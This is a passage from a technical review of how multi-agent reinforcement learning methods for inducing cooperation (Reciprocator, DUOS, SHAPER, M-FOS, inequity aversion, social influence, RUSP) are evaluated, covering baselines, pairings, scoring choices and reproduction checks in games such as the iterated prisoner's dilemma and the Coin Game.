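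Being cooperative is different from making others cooperate. Zhou and colleagues argue that all methods that reward agents for the group's welfare share a weakness: the agents may do less harm themselves, but they can't regulate a selfish partner. A group-reward agent is therefore a weak baseline. It scores -3, the worst result in the game, so beating it doesn't show that an agent can make others cooperate.

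A group-reward agent is still a necessary control, because in some games caring about the group's reward is enough to make a selfish learner cooperate. In Stag Hunt, for example, a partner that always hunts stag makes hunting stag the learner's best choice. If a new agent gets the learner to cooperate there, but a group-reward agent does equally well in its place, the result isn't evidence of skilful influence. In Cleanup, by contrast, the group-reward agent in the LASE experiment did all the cleaning itself.

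Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call joint reward "not a relevant baseline" because they study how individual agents come to behave altruistically, and joint reward assumes the altruism from the start. They also object that joint reward gives an agent credit for work that others did, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. This problem grows with the number of agents. The group's reward may also be private.

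These are good reasons not to treat group-reward agents as rivals. But leaving them out altogether means readers of the paper can't tell how much of the available reward its agents obtained.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues instead penalise an agent for unequal rewards, using a model from behavioural economics. With $N$ players, agent $i$ trains on

$$\tilde r^i=r^i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha\,[r^j-r^i]_+ +\beta\,[r^i-r^j]_+\Big),$$

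where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ penalises being behind, which the paper likens to envy, and $\beta$ penalises being ahead, which it likens to guilt. (The paper's theoretical appendix swaps the two letters.)

In the IPD, a lone defector finishes 3 points ahead, so guilt changes its reward from 0 to $-3\beta$. Mutual cooperation gives each agent -1, so if $\beta$ is above one-third, an agent facing a cooperator does better by cooperating. Against a defector, guilt has no effect, because a cooperator is behind and two defectors are level, so defecting is still the better response. Two guilty agents therefore have two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, much as in Stag Hunt.

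In larger games, players collect rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade:

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t.$$

The fading rate, set by $\lambda$, matters as much as the weights. "Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" reports its strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. Without running totals, a guilt weight of 0.05 would reduce a lone defector's reward in the IPD by only 0.15 for its 3-point lead, far less than the 1 point it gains by defecting. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9 and nothing else happened, the same lead would keep reducing its reward at every later step, for a total reduction of 1.5. Anyone who uses this baseline in a new game therefore has to tune $\lambda$ along with the weights. The baseline also requires each agent to see every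 other player's rewards.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back once agents strip a patch bare. In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents cleaned consistently, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. But this worked only when most of the group was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that "our guilty agents are quite exploitable". Envy didn't help in Cleanup.

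In Harvest, a single envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to preserve the apples. It did this by fining players who took too many. Every player in both games can fine the others, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. The envious agent's bonus gave it a reason to punish, but the fines induced the others to cooperate, so the result belongs with the methods that use an incentive channel.

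The fines were also very wasteful, since each one removed 51 points of reward from the group and an apple is worth 1 point. The fixed-rule control for fines would be useful here too.

Any method with a bonus would be worth testing with the bonus delayed, as a control. When Hughes and colleagues delayed their penalty, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalty helps largely by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up in their rewards much later.

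### Social influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. Agent $k$ trains on $\alpha e^k+\beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its reward from the game and

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\big].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s next action given the action $k$ took. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions $k$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, so the bonus is large when $k$'s action greatly changed what $j$ was likely to do.

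The bonus does not depend on the direction of that difference. Suppose $k$ helps or harms $j$ with equal probability, and $j$ cooperates 90% of the time after help and 10% of the time after harm. On average $j$ cooperates 50% of the time, and the bonus is about 0.37 whether $k$ helps or harms. If the two rates were swapped, so that $j$ cooperated mostly after harm, the bonus would be the same. Zhou and colleagues criticise the method for this reason, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way.

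The groups in Cleanup and Harvest did earn more. In the clearest example, from Cleanup, one agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple outside the neighbour's field of view. This coordination is useful, but it depends on some players knowing things that others don't. The IPD has no such private information, so success in Cleanup is a poor guide to how well the method would work there.

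The first experiment is well designed for testing influence, because only some agents received the bonus and they could influence only those without it. The control is also well chosen, since its agents could see one another's actions but received no bonus for influence. Unfortunately, Jaques and colleagues report the group's total reward, which can rise because the influencer itself behaves better. They also report the best of the settings they tried for each method.

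Later experiments let every agent influence every other. In one, each agent predicts the others' actions with its own model and no longer needs access to their policies. Jaques and colleagues report that influence agents scored higher than inequity-averse agents, which scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. LIO's developers gave their reviewers the opposite ranking for Cleanup. The two rankings may refer to different versions of the method, so anyone who quotes a score for "social influence" should name the version.

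### How the Reciprocator's bonus works

The Reciprocator's bonus depends on how its actions affect the opponent's return and on how the opponent has treated it so far. Zhou and colleagues build the bonus in three steps.

The first quantity is value influence. Let $Q_j(s,\mathbf a)$ be the return that player $j$ can expect after all players take the actions $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. Player $i$'s influence on $j$ is

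$$I_{i\to j}=Q_j(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^i(a')\,Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf a^{-i},a')\big),$$

where $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions and $\pi^i(a')$ for the probability that $i$ takes action $a'$. It measures how much better $i$'s actual move was for $j$ than $i$'s usual behaviour would have been.

The influence balance keeps a running score between the Reciprocator, $r$, and its opponent, $o$:

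$$B_t=B_{t-1}+I_{o\to r}-I_{r\to o}.$$

It rises when the opponent helps the Reciprocator and falls when the Reciprocator helps the opponent. The bonus is the product of the old balance and the Reciprocator's new influence:

$$b_t=B_{t-1}\,I_{r\to o}.$$

The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so the Reciprocator gains by returning help for help and harm for harm.

Take one step of the IPD, ignoring later rounds, with both players cooperating half the time. Cooperating gives the other player 2 points more than defecting does. Compared with the average, cooperating therefore has an influence of +1 and defecting has one of -1. Suppose the Reciprocator cooperates in the first round and the opponent defects. The balance moves from 0 to $0-1-1=-2$. In the next round the Reciprocator has these options:

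| Reciprocator's move | Influence on opponent | Bonus | Bonus at the IPD weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | -1 | +2 | +10 |
| Cooperates | +1 | -2 | -10 |

Retaliating is clearly better. If the opponent cooperates while the Reciprocator retaliates, the balance becomes $-2+1+1=0$. If the opponent had cooperated and the Reciprocator had defected in the first round, the balance would have been +2, and cooperating would have earned the bonus.

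Unlike amTFT, the Reciprocator doesn't need a cooperative policy, because it compares its opponent's actions with that opponent's usual behaviour, which it estimates from stored past games. If it used only the latest games, an opponent could change what counts as usual by changing how it plays.

Measuring influence against the opponent's usual behaviour also makes the bonus shrink as the opponent becomes more predictable. Once an opponent cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating again has an influence of only 0.2. In sampled play of the IPD, Zhou and colleagues saw the Reciprocator's cooperation rate rise and fall in cycles. They explain that when the naive learner became predictable, the bonus shrank and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. Exploiting a cooperative learner then made the bonus negative, and the learner defected more often, until the Reciprocator returned to cooperating.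 A score taken at one point in the cycle could be too high or too low, so a comparison should average over several cycles.

### Whether the dilemma is still there

If every player trains on rewards that differ from the original game's, the researchers may have solved an easier game instead of the dilemma. This is clearest with two group-reward agents, since cooperating is the better move for each of them in every round.

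Khan and colleagues similarly complain in the SHAPER paper that methods that avoid unconditional defection in large games rely heavily on reward shaping, which "blurs the line between the problem setting" and the method. They also object that methods such as social influence and gifting change the agents' objectives and alter the underlying game.

Zhou and colleagues discuss the objection for the Coin Game, where they paired two Reciprocators. They acknowledge that someone could argue the two bonuses turn the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the bonus encourages an agent to shape its opponent, which it can do by cooperating, and doesn't reward cooperation for its own sake.

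The IPD example partly supports them. If both players cooperate in the first round, their influences cancel and the balance stays at 0, so neither receives a bonus for cooperating in the next round. Mutual defection also leaves the balance at 0. The bonus therefore doesn't reward mutual cooperation the way group reward does.

But the Reciprocator's bonus does remove a hard part of the problem. A selfish agent has to discover that retaliating now will increase its reward later, after its opponent has learned from it, whereas the Reciprocator earns a bonus as soon as it retaliates. When two Reciprocators meet, each also has a partner that is rewarded for reciprocating. Their success shows that agents with the bonus do well together, but it doesn't show what either would achieve with a partner that lacks it.

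The complaint is much weaker when only one player has the bonus. The other player has the same moves and rewards as in the original game, so it still faces the same dilemma. It makes no difference to that player whether the agent reciprocates because of a bonus or because of the extra term in LOLA's gradient.

### One changed agent against an unchanged learner

An experiment can separate the two explanations by pairing one agent that has the bonus with a selfish learner that doesn't, and scoring both on the original rewards. The main result is how often the learner cooperates. Two controls should each take the bonus agent's place: an ordinary selfish learner, to measure cooperation without the bonus, and a group-reward agent, to measure the effect of a partner that is simply rewarded for the group's results. If the learner cooperates more with the bonus agent than with either control, the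 bonus agent has probably induced that cooperation.

Zhou and colleagues ran the main part of this test in both games, and it answers the objection better than their written reply does. In the Coin Game, a selfish PPO learner collected a larger share of coins of its own colour when it played a Reciprocator. Zhou and colleagues also checked that this came from the learner's choice of colour and not from collecting fewer coins.

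The experiments don't include a group-reward agent, which matters in the Coin Game. A kind player leaves the learner's coins alone, so more of them are available to the learner. Suppose the learner still grabs everything it can, and gets all the coins of its own colour and half of the others. Two-thirds of its coins are then its own colour, compared with half when both players are greedy, even though what it wants hasn't changed. The number of coins it collects may reveal this, but only if it has time to pick up the extra ones. Running a group-reward agent against the same learner would show how much of the increase in its share of own-colour coins comes from availability.

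The comparison should also control for skill, because a competent agent can beat a beginner to every coin and prevent it from learning anything. To do this, Khan and colleagues train one naive learner against another, freeze it, and let a fresh learner play against it. In their grid-world prisoner's dilemma, the frozen learner earned 6.33 and the fresh one 6.96, little more than the 5.56 that two beginners each earned by learning together. SHAPER and its opponent each earned more than 21, so competence at the game can't account for most of that result.

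### Changing the reward only during training

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, avoids part of the objection by restoring the original rewards before scoring. In every training episode, the method, RUSP, changes how much each agent's reward depends on the others' rewards. If $r$ is the list of the players' game rewards, the agents train on $Tr$, where $T$ is a random matrix whose rows each add up to 1. A first row of 0.7 and 0.3 means the first player receives 70% of its own reward plus 30% of the second player's.

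Each agent sees only a noisy version of $T$, and the amount of noise differs between agents. An agent that doesn't know whether the other player is a friend has to judge from that player's behavior. Baker expected this uncertainty to produce agents that react to others instead of following a fixed plan. During evaluation, every agent receives only its own reward and knows this for certain.

The training games are often easier than the final one. Baker's prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets -2. Cooperating is better in a single round if the other player's reward has a weight above one-third. With two players, half the episodes have no reward sharing. In the other half, the random weights exceed one-third three times out of four, so an agent has a direct reason to cooperate in about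 38% of episodes. A comparison should therefore count RUSP's training as preparation, like that of M-FOS or SHAPER.

In the original game, selfish PPO agents ended in mutual defection, while agents trained with RUSP cooperated with one another. To test whether the RUSP agents cooperated unconditionally, Baker had them play against a policy that always defects and one that always cooperates. The agents defected more against the defector, so they had learned to reciprocate.

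This test revealed a failure that self-play would have missed. When both agents had the same level of uncertainty and saw different noisy values, they cooperated with each other, but they also often kept cooperating with a constant defector. When they saw identical values, they ended up defecting against each other.

However, one of Baker's criteria is lenient. In an experiment on how evenly agents share rewards, Baker counts a policy as reciprocal if it defects just one more time against the defector than against the cooperator. Tit-for-tat would defect nine more times over ten rounds. The defector and the cooperator also don't learn, so these matches can't show that a RUSP agent would lead a selfish learner to cooperate. Freezing the agent and training a new learner against it, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with amTFT, would test that directly.

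### What the reviewers said about the baselines

The most common complaint in the reviews of Baker's paper, raised by three of the four reviewers, was that purely selfish agents were the only baseline. Baker replied that there was no obvious method to compare with, since no earlier method had produced both reciprocity and team formation. Baker added that the reviewers hadn't suggested any, and that running the many methods that achieve only some of these behaviours would take enough work for a separate paper.

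The point about compute is reasonable for the largest experiments. In Oasis, a physics simulation in which three agents compete for enough food to keep two alive, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. But the standard in the first argument is too high. A baseline only has to be competitive on the behaviour an experiment measures, and for reciprocity in the IPD, both LOLA and fixed tit-for-tat were available. A pair of agents trained on a fixed share of each other's reward would also have been a useful control for the randomness in RUSP.

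According to the meta-review on the NeurIPS site, two reviewers considered the paper ground-breaking, while the other two still had their main concerns after the reply and thought it wasn't ready. The meta-reviewer wanted more theory and more context from earlier research, doubted that the experiments showed how robust the method was, and could see little difference between the agents' rewards in Oasis, but still recommended the paper as one the conference could accept.

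The missing comparison is hardest to excuse in Cleanup and Harvest. Baker reports results comparable to those of inequity aversion and social influence but doesn't compare them directly, because the earlier papers used different learning algorithms. Re-running the earlier methods with PPO would have removed that difference. Inequity aversion is one of the easiest baselines to add to an existing experiment, since it mostly requires adding one term to the reward and tuning its weights. Baker was already using the game code that Jaques and colleagues had released.

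## Choosing the pairings and the score

Baker's RUSP agents cooperated with one another, but some also kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Pairing the agents only with each other would not have shown this, so a designer has to choose who plays whom as well as whose reward counts. Either choice can change which method wins a tournament, even if every agent plays as before.

### What self-play can show

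In self-play, both players use the same method. Lee and colleagues test self-play because the result predicts what would happen if many people adopted that method. It also shows whether two agents using the method can sustain cooperation.

Self-play can't show that one agent influenced the other, because each agent's partner may already have been willing to cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players earn -1 each in the IPD, and so do two agents trained on the group's reward, even though a group-reward agent would keep cooperating with a partner that exploited it.

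In the Coin Game, DUOS had the highest self-play score of the five entrants, about 0.014 points per step, compared with an average of zero for two greedy players. But its learned rule did no shaping. The rule can only multiply an ordinary learning step by a number between -1 and 1, and it settled on values from 0.99 to 1.00, so DUOS learned almost exactly as a plain learner would.

In the IPD, DUOS learned to cooperate with itself. Two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% near the end. The same rule exploited the naive learner, so a reader who saw only the self-play result would misjudge how DUOS treats other agents.

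Two copies may also cooperate because they learned the same convention in the same training run. Lee and colleagues tested this by pairing DUOS agents from different runs and got similar results. But both agents were still trained the same way, and self-play was a large part of that training.

Cross-play, which pairs different methods, is a harder test. Khan and colleagues trained three shapers against naive learners and then matched them with each other in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, with no further training. Each figure is the row player's reward per episode:

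| | Against SHAPER | Against the Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Self-play scores would not have predicted how agents did in two mixed pairings. SHAPER and M-FOS each scored about 16 with their own copies, but only 7.32 and 5.08 with each other. The Good Shepherd scored 0 with its own copy and over 20 with SHAPER.

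### The Reciprocator's round robin

Showing that an agent induces cooperation requires a partner that wouldn't cooperate otherwise. A naive learner is suitable because two naive learners playing each other end up in mutual defection. But this pairing tests the agent against only one kind of learner, so researchers often run a round robin, in which every method plays every other.

Zhou and colleagues ran one in the IPD with exact gradients. These are the rewards in each match between two different methods, with standard errors below 0.01:

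| First player / second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator / M-FOS | -1.06 | -0.98 | -2.04 |
| Reciprocator / naive learner | -1.03 | -1.06 | -2.09 |
| Reciprocator / LOLA | -1.05 | -1.08 | -2.13 |
| Reciprocator / M-MAML | -1.05 | -1.13 | -2.18 |
| M-FOS / LOLA | -1.02 | -1.02 | -2.04 |
| M-FOS / M-MAML | -0.81 | -1.56 | -2.37 |
| M-FOS / naive learner | -0.65 | -1.88 | -2.53 |
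| LOLA / M-MAML | -1.04 | -1.15 | -2.19 |
| LOLA / naive learner | -1.30 | -1.52 | -2.82 |
| M-MAML / naive learner | -1.25 | -1.28 | -2.53 |

In self-play, M-FOS agents earned -1.01 each, Reciprocators -1.06, LOLA agents -1.09, M-MAML agents -1.17 and naive learners -1.98.

The paper doesn't turn this into a ranking, and the winner depends on whose reward goes into the average. Leaving out self-play, the averages are as follows (totals can be off by 0.01 because of rounding):

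| Method | Own reward | Opponents' reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | -0.87 | -1.38 | -2.25 |
| Reciprocator | -1.05 | -1.06 | -2.11 |
| LOLA | -1.11 | -1.19 | -2.30 |
| M-MAML | -1.27 | -1.05 | -2.32 |
| Naive learner | -1.44 | -1.06 | -2.49 |

M-FOS ranks first if methods are scored by their own reward, but the Reciprocator ranks first if they are scored by the total reward of both players. Every match that included a Reciprocator had a total between -2.04 and -2.18, close to the -2 that full cooperation gives. This is strong evidence that the Reciprocator reaches cooperation with all four of the other methods, at least with the information and practice it had in that experiment.

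An agent can raise its opponents' reward by being easy to exploit, so the opponents' reward is a poor score by itself. By that measure the naive learner does as well as the Reciprocator, because M-FOS exploited the naive learner and earned -0.65. A paper should therefore report what both players earned.

In the Coin Game, Zhou and colleagues tested each method only against a naive learner and against itself. They did not run a full round robin, partly because M-FOS would have needed too many training episodes against the slow-learning Reciprocator. Their evidence that the Reciprocator resists exploitation by M-FOS therefore comes only from the IPD.

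The naive learner had a higher share of own-colour coins when paired with the Reciprocator than with M-FOS, and both the learner and the Reciprocator ended with positive rewards. In self-play, two Reciprocators, both with the reciprocal bonus, did much better than two M-FOS agents.

### How DUOS came first

Lee and colleagues ran a larger tournament, with five games and up to nine methods. In the matrix games, each pair of methods played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches for each combination of their training runs. Most trained methods had five training runs, and SHAPER had three. A method's score is its own average reward against the other entrants, excluding self-play.

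DUOS came first in the IPD, second in Matching Pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. It was first overall among the four methods that played all five games. The paper is a preprint under review, and its own researchers developed the winning method, so an independent tournament would be very useful.

In the IPD, DUOS had the highest average, 2.18 points per round, although six of its eight opponents outscored it. The average is based on points scored, regardless of who won each match. Lee and colleagues point out that a player who wins by 2.10 to 1.30 scores less than one who gets 3 points through mutual cooperation. They compare this with Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent.

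DUOS lost its six matches by at most 0.27 per round and beat the naive learner by about 3.07. The pattern reversed in Stag Hunt, where DUOS outscored all six opponents but came fifth. A player can outscore its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and both then miss the 4 points each could have earned by hunting stag together. Counting wins would therefore reward the wrong behaviour in a study of cooperation.

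The matches with the naive learner are the most relevant to inducing cooperation:

| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive learner's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 5.50 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 5.10 |
| POLA-OM* | 3.75 | 1.26 | 5.01 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.96 |
| M-FOS-H | 3.13 | 1.83 | 4.96 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| COALA-PG* | 2.02 | 1.93 | 3.95 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 | 3.01 |

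DUOS ranks first by its own reward, sixth by the pair's total reward, and last by the learner's reward. Two players who always cooperate earn 6 between them. If one always defects and the other always cooperates, they earn 5, so DUOS's total of 4.86 is close to what constant exploitation produces.

LOLA-OM's total of 5.50 per round means that both players cooperated in at least half of the rounds. The two players' payoffs add up to 5 when one exploits the other, 6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, so exploitation alone would average only 5.

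Lee and colleagues trained DUOS to maximise its own return, so their score suits their claim. A paper about inducing cooperation would need to score agents by the total reward or the learner's reward, and on either measure LOLA-OM ranks above DUOS in this tournament.

The total also has a weakness under these payoffs, because it is almost as high when one player exploits the other as when both cooperate. The naive learner has the highest total in the IPD tournament, averaging 4.67 over all opponents, compared with 4.03 for both DUOS and the Reciprocator. Most entrants exploited the naive learner, and each of those matches had a total of nearly 5. Reporting each player's reward and the share of rounds in which both cooperated is safer.

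In the Coin Game, SHAPER won with an average reward of 0.334 per step, but the combined reward in each of its four pairings was between -0.22 and -0.27. The best combined reward for any two different methods was 0.014, so none of these pairs cooperated meaningfully. The tournament ranking mostly reflected how well each method exploited the others.

The length of a lifetime also affected that ranking. The Reciprocator came last, but each lifetime lasted only 16 episodes, and in the Reciprocator's own paper its influence on the learner appeared only after about 25. Lee and colleagues mention this and also give the scores without the Reciprocator.

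### How the other entrants change the result

A round robin gives every opponent equal weight, so adding or removing one can reorder the rest. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to Chicken after they had calculated the first scores, and they published both versions:

| Method | Score without SHAPER | Rank | Score with SHAPER | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 | 1 | 1.52 | 3 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.78 | 2 | 1.49 | 4 |
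| Reciprocator | 1.70 | 3 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 4 | 1.53 | 2 |
| POLA-OM* | 1.60 | 5 | 1.34 | 6 |
| M-FOS | 1.60 | 6 | 1.34 | 7 |
| SHAPER | | | 1.35 | 5 |

SHAPER drives straight in Chicken and DUOS doesn't swerve, so they mostly crash and DUOS earns 0.07 per round. The naive learner swerves against SHAPER and earns 0.98. Adding this one match moved the naive learner from fourth to second and DUOS from first to third.

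The naive learner has a similar effect in the IPD. Without the naive learner's matches, DUOS is still first, with 1.93, but the Reciprocator rises from seventh to about level with SHAPER for third. The Reciprocator's low rank comes largely from the 1.08 it earned against the naive learner.

To combine the five games, Lee and colleagues rescale each game's scores so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

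$$n=\frac{\text{score}-\text{worst score}}{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}.$$

Rescaling rewards by the gap between the best and worst entrants makes the scores depend on the field a second time. In Chicken that gap is 0.22 points, compared with 0.64 in the IPD, so the same difference in reward counts about three times as much in Chicken. When SHAPER joined, the naive learner's rescaled Chicken score rose from 0.196 to 0.868, even though its reward fell.

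DUOS's overall lead depends on including Chicken. Its five-game average is 0.815 and SHAPER's is 0.713, but SHAPER scored just 0.032 in Chicken. Without that game, SHAPER would average 0.88 and DUOS 0.81. The published 95% intervals, 0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS and 0.64 to 0.78 for SHAPER, reflect only differences between training runs, not the choice of games.

An agent's rank can fall even when its score improves. In the field without SHAPER, Lee and colleagues replaced the DUOS rule trained on the IPD with one trained on Chicken. DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank dropped from first to third. The new rule gives way to players that drive straight, which avoids crashes but raised M-FOS's score from 1.60 to 2.31. The new rule was also easier to exploit. An opponent trained to exploit it gained 0.885 more than tit-for-tat would, compared with 0.020 more against the old rule.

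Researchers should choose the entrants, the games and the score before they see any results. They should also publish both players' rewards in every pairing, as Lee and colleagues did, so that readers can try other weightings. It also helps to drop each entrant in turn and check whether the winner changes.

### Partners the agent has never met

In a round robin, agents may face opponents they know from training. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test games, separates the training partners from the test partners. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes, the agents under test, called the focal population, train in a game and learn its rules. In the test, they play the same game with a background population they have never met, usually alongside some familiar agents.

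The score is the average return of the focal agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) lets designers train their agents however they like, including with access to the other players' rewards and observations. That information isn't available in the test, so a policy that relies on it will do badly. This enforces the information condition without having to check how each method trains.

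The protocol needs two changes before it can support a claim about inducing cooperation. Its score leaves out what the background players earn, so an agent that exploits them can score very well. It also measures how trained policies perform with unfamiliar players, but not whether those players learn to behave differently. A suitable version would fill the background population with learners whose algorithms never appeared in training, let them update throughout a lifetime, and report their rewards and how often they cooperate.

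Testing an agent with an unfamiliar partner is different from testing it in an unfamiliar game. Lee and colleagues used their IPD rule in Chicken and Stag Hunt without retraining it, so the games were new, but one of the opponents was still a naive learner like those in training. Melting Pot instead tests agents with new partners in a game they already know.

### When the opponent never gets to learn

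An agent can earn a high score by preventing its opponent from learning, as Khan and colleagues saw when their shapers took every coin before a new learner could reach it.

Zhou and colleagues report the same problem with M-FOS. Their naive learner collected far fewer coins against M-FOS than against the other opponents. It collected coins at close to the best possible rate against the Reciprocator.

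The learner's share of own-colour coins would not show this difference by itself. A learner that picks up 16 coins, 12 of them its own colour, has a share of 75%, and so does a learner that picks up only 4 coins, 3 of them its own colour.

The total reward can hide suppression as well. Each coin that goes to the player of its own colour adds 1 to the total, and each coin that goes to the other player subtracts 1. Suppose that 20 coins appear, ten of each colour:

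| Behaviour | Agent's reward | Learner's reward | Total | Coins the learner collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take any coin at equal speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The agent takes every coin | 20 | -20 | 0 | 0 |
| Each takes only its own colour | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Researchers need both the total and the learner's coin count to distinguish greedy play, complete suppression and cooperation. A total of zero could result from greedy play or complete suppression, and a count of ten coins for the learner could result from greedy play or cooperation.

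Khan and colleagues checked new learners in the Coin Game by pairing them with a frozen, skilled naive learner. The new learners struggled even here until each was shown the board with itself at the centre, after which they collected about as many coins as their skilled opponent. A learner that fails this check may score poorly against a shaper only because it is a beginner.

### When a fixed policy does the work

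An agent may appear to steer a learner step by step when one unchanging policy would have had the same effect. The control that Lee and colleagues ran for DUOS, in which it used its final policy from the first match onwards, tests for this. It changed both players' rewards as well as the learner's cooperation:

| Measure | Original run | Final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
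| DUOS's reward per round over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's reward per round over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

All five training runs gave the same pattern, but this test rules out only the fixed policy that DUOS reaches by the end of a lifetime. That policy defects in most rounds, so a learner that faces it from the start has little reason to cooperate. A fixed policy that rewards cooperation could do much better.

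Khan and colleagues' results in an IPD with 100 rounds per episode show how much better. The Good Shepherd plays one fixed policy, while SHAPER and M-FOS adapt:

| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive learner's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | -0.1 | -2.8 | -2.9 |
| M-FOS | -0.6 | -2.3 | -2.9 |
| Good Shepherd | -1.0 | -1.3 | -2.3 |
| Another naive learner | -2.0 | -2.0 | -4.0 |

The fixed policy brought the pair closest to full cooperation. Adapting to the learner helped SHAPER and M-FOS get more reward for themselves, mostly by lowering the learner's reward. Researchers who claim that an agent has to adapt to induce cooperation should therefore test a trained fixed policy as well as the agent's final policy.

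The test also works in the other direction. Khan and colleagues stopped the naive learner from updating after two episodes of the IPD. SHAPER adapted to the fixed policy and exploited it, scoring -0.8, while a version that lost its memory between episodes scored -1.25. The learner scored -2.0 against the full SHAPER and -1.75 against the other version, so success on this test shows that an agent tracks its opponent's learning, not that it is cooperative.

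### Why the Coin Game isn't enough

The Coin Game is the usual next step after the IPD, but Khan and colleagues traced the Good Shepherd's success there to a flaw in the game, which doesn't require memory. An agent can often work out what its opponent just did from the current board. For example, if both players and a coin share a square, the players almost certainly went for the same coin and a new one appeared beneath them. One of them was therefore taking a coin that wasn't its own. The only other explanation is a chance starting position, which occurs in 0.12% of cases.

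A good Coin Game result therefore can't show that an agent remembers how its opponent has behaved, which reciprocity normally requires. To test that, Khan and colleagues built their own version of a Melting Pot game, "IPD in the Matrix", the grid-world prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on an 8×8 grid. When one player hits another with a beam and both hold coins, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's chance of cooperating is the share of its coins that are "cooperate" coins, so a player with one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins has a 25% chance of cooperating.

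Each player sees only part of the grid and can't see what the other is holding until after they interact. Khan and colleagues also placed the coins at random, because they found fixed positions could let agents succeed without memory. The need for memory is clearest in their Matching Pennies version, where the Good Shepherd scored exactly 0 against a naive learner, while SHAPER scored 0.14 and M-FOS 0.11.

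Memory mattered less for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma version. Two naive learners earned a total of 11.1 per episode, the Good Shepherd and its learner earned 40.5, and SHAPER and its learner earned 43.9. The agent without memory therefore achieved about 90% of SHAPER's improvement in the total. (That figure is uncertain. An appendix gives a median of 6.84 for the Good Shepherd's learner, which is incompatible with the mean of 24.35 and standard deviation of 0.83 used here. A longer run in another appendix supports the higher figure.)

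These games also take a lot of computing power. Training one shaper on the prisoner's dilemma version took about five days on a machine with eight GPUs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the Coin Game's weakness but lacked the computing power to test the Reciprocator on such games. They argue that the Reciprocator should work on them because it stores past games and keeps a running balance of help and harm, but they leave the experiment to future work.

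## Checking that each baseline works as its authors reported

Even with well-chosen opponents and scores, a badly tuned or wrongly coded baseline makes the new method look better than it is. The team running the comparison would look for a bug if its own agent scored poorly, but it has little reason to question a baseline's poor score, which looks like success for the new method.

A single setting can change whether a new agent outscores a baseline. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS earns 0.20 against a naive learner in Matching Pennies. When Lee and colleagues used the learning rate printed in that paper, 0.0002, they got 0.134. With the rate of 0.002 from the released training script, they got 0.194. A new agent that earned 0.17 would score higher than M-FOS trained at the printed rate but lower than M-FOS trained at the script's rate.

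### Setting up a check

A reproduction check tests whether a re-run baseline matches its authors' reported result. It needs several runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because one run may succeed or fail by luck. The steps are:

1. Choose a published result with a number attached, and copy its game, payoffs and episode length.
2. Write down what will count as a pass, including how many runs must reach it.
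3. Run the baseline on new seeds.
4. Run a control that ought to fail, such as a naive learner in the baseline's place.
5. Admit the baseline, admit it with a warning (a "flag"), or exclude it, and publish the scores in every case.

A team has to set the pass mark before the runs, because if it sees a disappointing score first, it can find a reason to accept it. Lee and colleagues set all their rules in advance, except for one later diagnostic. In the IPD, M-FOS had to score within 0.1 of its published -0.51 against a naive learner, and the learner had to score within 0.2 of its published -2.14. In the Coin Game, two of three runs had to reach marks that work out to three-quarters of the published figures.

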